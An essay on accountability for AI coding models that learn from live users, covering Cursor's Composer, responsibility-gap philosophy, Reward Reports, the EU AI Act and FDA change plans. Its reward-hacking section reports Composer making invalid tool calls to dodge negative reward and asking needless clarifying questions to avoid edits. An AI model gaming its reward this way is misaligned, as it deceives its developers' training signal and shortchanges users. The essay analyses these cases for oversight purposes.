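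In September 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Composer's cycle took about five hours. Short cycles suit the policy-gradient formula, which averages over the current policy's own actions. Once the weights change, the reactions already collected apply to an older policy, and the simplest way to get new ones is to put the new checkpoint in front of users.

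Suppose a programmer discovers on 31 March that Composer removed a security check from her code on 1 March. At one update every five hours, Cursor could have replaced the weights 144 times since then. Giving the current model the same task would only show what that model does. To find out why the check was removed, an investigator would need the checkpoint that removed it, along with the code and instructions it was given. If Cursor has deleted that checkpoint, nobody can examine the model that made the change. Cursor doesn't say in either post how long it keeps old weights.

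### Reward hacking with real users

Composer found at least two ways to exploit its live reward. Agents call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

The update rule explains how a model could learn this even though no one rewards a broken call. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success on a hard task. An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalizes. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

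The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved something a good assistant sometimes should do. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions, and the share of responses with an edit fell sharply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

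Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but argue that exploits are also harder to get away with, because real users complain when they don't get what they want. Their examples only partly support this. In the first, the system discarded the evidence before it could count against the model. In the second, staff had to step in. Users also can't react to problems they haven't noticed. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a security flaw that surfaces months later has no effect on the reward for the edit that caused it.

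Cursor tests each checkpoint before serving it, and a comparison on live users found improvements. For instance, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But these tests measure performance, so a company that also relied on probes would have to check separately at every update that the probes still worked, and five hours between updates leaves little time for that. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each would learn from different users, so findings about one customer's model might not hold for another's.

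### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that keep learning after release can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. If the machine works as described, the operator has control and is responsible for the results. The manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as described.

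A learning machine doesn't fit this scheme, because it changes its own rules after release. Matthias's example is an elevator system that uses RL to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the behaviour came from what the system had learned in that building, and the building's operator couldn't have predicted it either.

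Matthias thought RL made the problem especially bad. A network that has finished training can at least be tested, but what an RL system has learned "cannot be fully checked, even indirectly, because it always changes". An RL system also learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow some errors. If the system controls elevators, a proof that it will eventually approach the best average waiting time doesn't help an executive who is kept waiting while it learns.

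Cursor has more control over Composer than the manufacturer has over the elevator in Matthias's example, which never stops learning. Composer's weights stay fixed for a few hours at a time, and Cursor can test them before release and go back to an earlier set if it has kept them. But Cursor still can't predict everything a checkpoint will do, and that is enough for Matthias's argument to apply.

Twenty years later, Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replied that the real difficulty is too many responsible people, not too few. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We wouldn't blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability,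 and holds that a person has it whenever they

- caused the harm, and
- had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Neither condition requires fault or foresight. If the lorry drives itself, Kiener looks for people who meet both conditions among the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the officials who checked that it met the standards, the designers of its interface and its users. The practical problem is then deciding who must answer for what.

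The two disagree mainly about what responsibility is. Matthias usually means the kind that justifies blame or liability. Kiener could agree that nobody deserves blame for the elevator and still hold that its maker owes the executive an answer, though an answer may not satisfy someone who wants compensation. Kiener's account also depends on the intuition about the driver, and he concedes that most philosophers don't regard this as genuine responsibility.

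Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny the gap for a different reason. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is control, because a machine should be built so that its risks are morally acceptable. On that view, a company that updates a model every five hours should have to show that the updating process is safe, since it can't examine every updated version in depth.

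An answer in Kiener's sense can be short and doesn't require a technical account of what went wrong. But a company that wants to escape blame has to show that it took proper care, which requires records of what it changed and why.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a document for this purpose. A Reward Report has six sections:

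- System details: who runs the system, and over what dates this reward is in use.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures included in the reward, other measures that people watch, and known cases of reward hacking.
- Institutional interface: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
- Implementation: how the developer built the reward, where the data come from and how often the system retrains.
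- Evaluation: test results, and how far they apply to real use.
- System maintenance: when to revise the report, and a changelog.

The developer schedules regular revisions and lists the events that force an extra one, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or an affected group demanding an audit. Each changelog entry gives the date of an update, the reason for it and what the developer has learned since the last report.

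A model card, the usual one-time description, covers a model's intended uses and test results at release. A company could publish a new card for every version, but Gilbert and colleagues think this would miss how successive updates affect people, why the developer chose the model's objective, and what evidence would show that the choice was wrong. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) adds that a model card is published with a model after someone has judged that its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas a Reward Report should help people make that judgement.

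Reward Reports also cover changes outside the model. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a fixed policy responds to what it observes. In behaviour feedback, data from use change the policy. In exogenous feedback, the world changes in response to the system. All three could affect Tab's acceptance rate. The rate might rise because the model improved or because programmers got used to its style and stopped reading its suggestions carefully, and the reward log would look the same in both cases.

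A good Reward Report for Composer would have listed the discarded tool calls under the reward's implementation, where a sceptical reader might have spotted the loophole. Its changelog would have recorded the fix. The report would not have shown how the network identified tasks that were likely to fail, or any hack that staff hadn't noticed.

There is little sign that companies have adopted the idea. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports, including one for BlenderBot 3, a 2022 chatbot by Meta that collected users' feedback for later updates. That report, which they worked on with the chatbot's designers, raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and what outputs would make it take the chatbot offline. In 2023, Gilbert and a co-author blamed slow adoption on confusion over RL's role in modern machine learning. In January 2026, the Reward Reports website still described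 one team member as about to join DeepMind for the summer of 2021. The project may still be active, but the outdated page gives no sign of wide use. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommended the format even for systems that don't use RL, as long as they keep adapting to data from their surroundings.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Three of its articles are relevant to learning after release.

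Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after release. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't expressly require providers to record which weights produced each output, or to keep those weights.

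Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Gilbert and colleagues give predictive policing as an example of such a feedback loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police made 60 of their last 100 arrests in the first. If the system sends 60% of patrols there, and arrests are proportional to patrols, the next 100 arrests will split 60 to 40 again and seem to confirm the original bias.

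Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider can therefore keep training without a new assessment as long as the results stay within the limits it described.

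The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Under those later dates, none of the three articles would bind providers yet. A general coding assistant like Composer would not normally count as high-risk.

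### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with them. Developers who sign its transparency chapter agree to keep each model's documentation up to date and to retain earlier versions for ten years. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's capabilities, risks and safeguards before release. They have to update the report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. They also report serious incidents.

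Abraham and Bucknall object that such rules depend on words like "material" and "substantial" without defining how much change qualifies. They propose three triggers instead. A large enough shift in capability or in what the model refuses would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behaviour on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. Companies would also have to log any change to a component such as a safety filter and disclose it within a set time. They admit that companies could learn to do well on the fixed tests while the model's behaviour drifts in ways the tests don't cover.

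A model that learns from live use can also drift past a threshold through many small updates. Suppose a developer runs a new full evaluation when a safety score changes by 5 points, and each update lowers the score by 0.2. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before, no update triggers an evaluation, although the score has fallen by 6 points after 30 updates, or about six days at Composer's pace. The developer therefore needs to keep the last fully evaluated version and compare each new checkpoint with it.

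### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical software get changes approved in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers both manual changes and changes that software makes automatically.

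A plan like this controls an update by its test results, so it won't stop a harmful change that the tests don't detect. Suppose it requires a program to find at least 90% of tumours on a set of 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a rare type. The old version finds 874 of the common tumours and 46 of the rare ones, or 92% of each. The new version finds 905 and 25. Its overall score rises to 93%, so it passes, even though it misses half of the rare tumours. Unless the plan sets a separate test for the rare type, the manufacturer could release this version and still comply with the plan.

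### Finding the policy behind a decision

Someone investigating a changed policy would learn something different from each of these records.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Report | Why the developer changed the reward, and which problems it had noticed | Habits nobody noticed, and how the network produces them |
| Event logs under the AI Act | When the system started to behave differently in use | Which weights were running, and what training caused the change |
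| Planned changes under the AI Act | Whether an update stayed within the limits assessed | What else changed within those limits |
| Safety report under the EU code | Capabilities and risks found at the last evaluation | Changes since then that the developer didn't consider material |
| FDA change plan | Which changes were allowed, and which tests they had to pass | Changes in behaviour that the tests don't measure |

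None of the five describes what happened inside the network, and a developer could keep them all without being able to rerun the checkpoint behind a disputed decision. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that every update should leave evidence that others can review and a way to return to the previous version. A developer who can return to an earlier version still has its weights, so an investigator can use them too, provided the logs show which checkpoint made the decision. At one update every five hours, the developer would keep about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Saving only the weights that changed should make this affordable.
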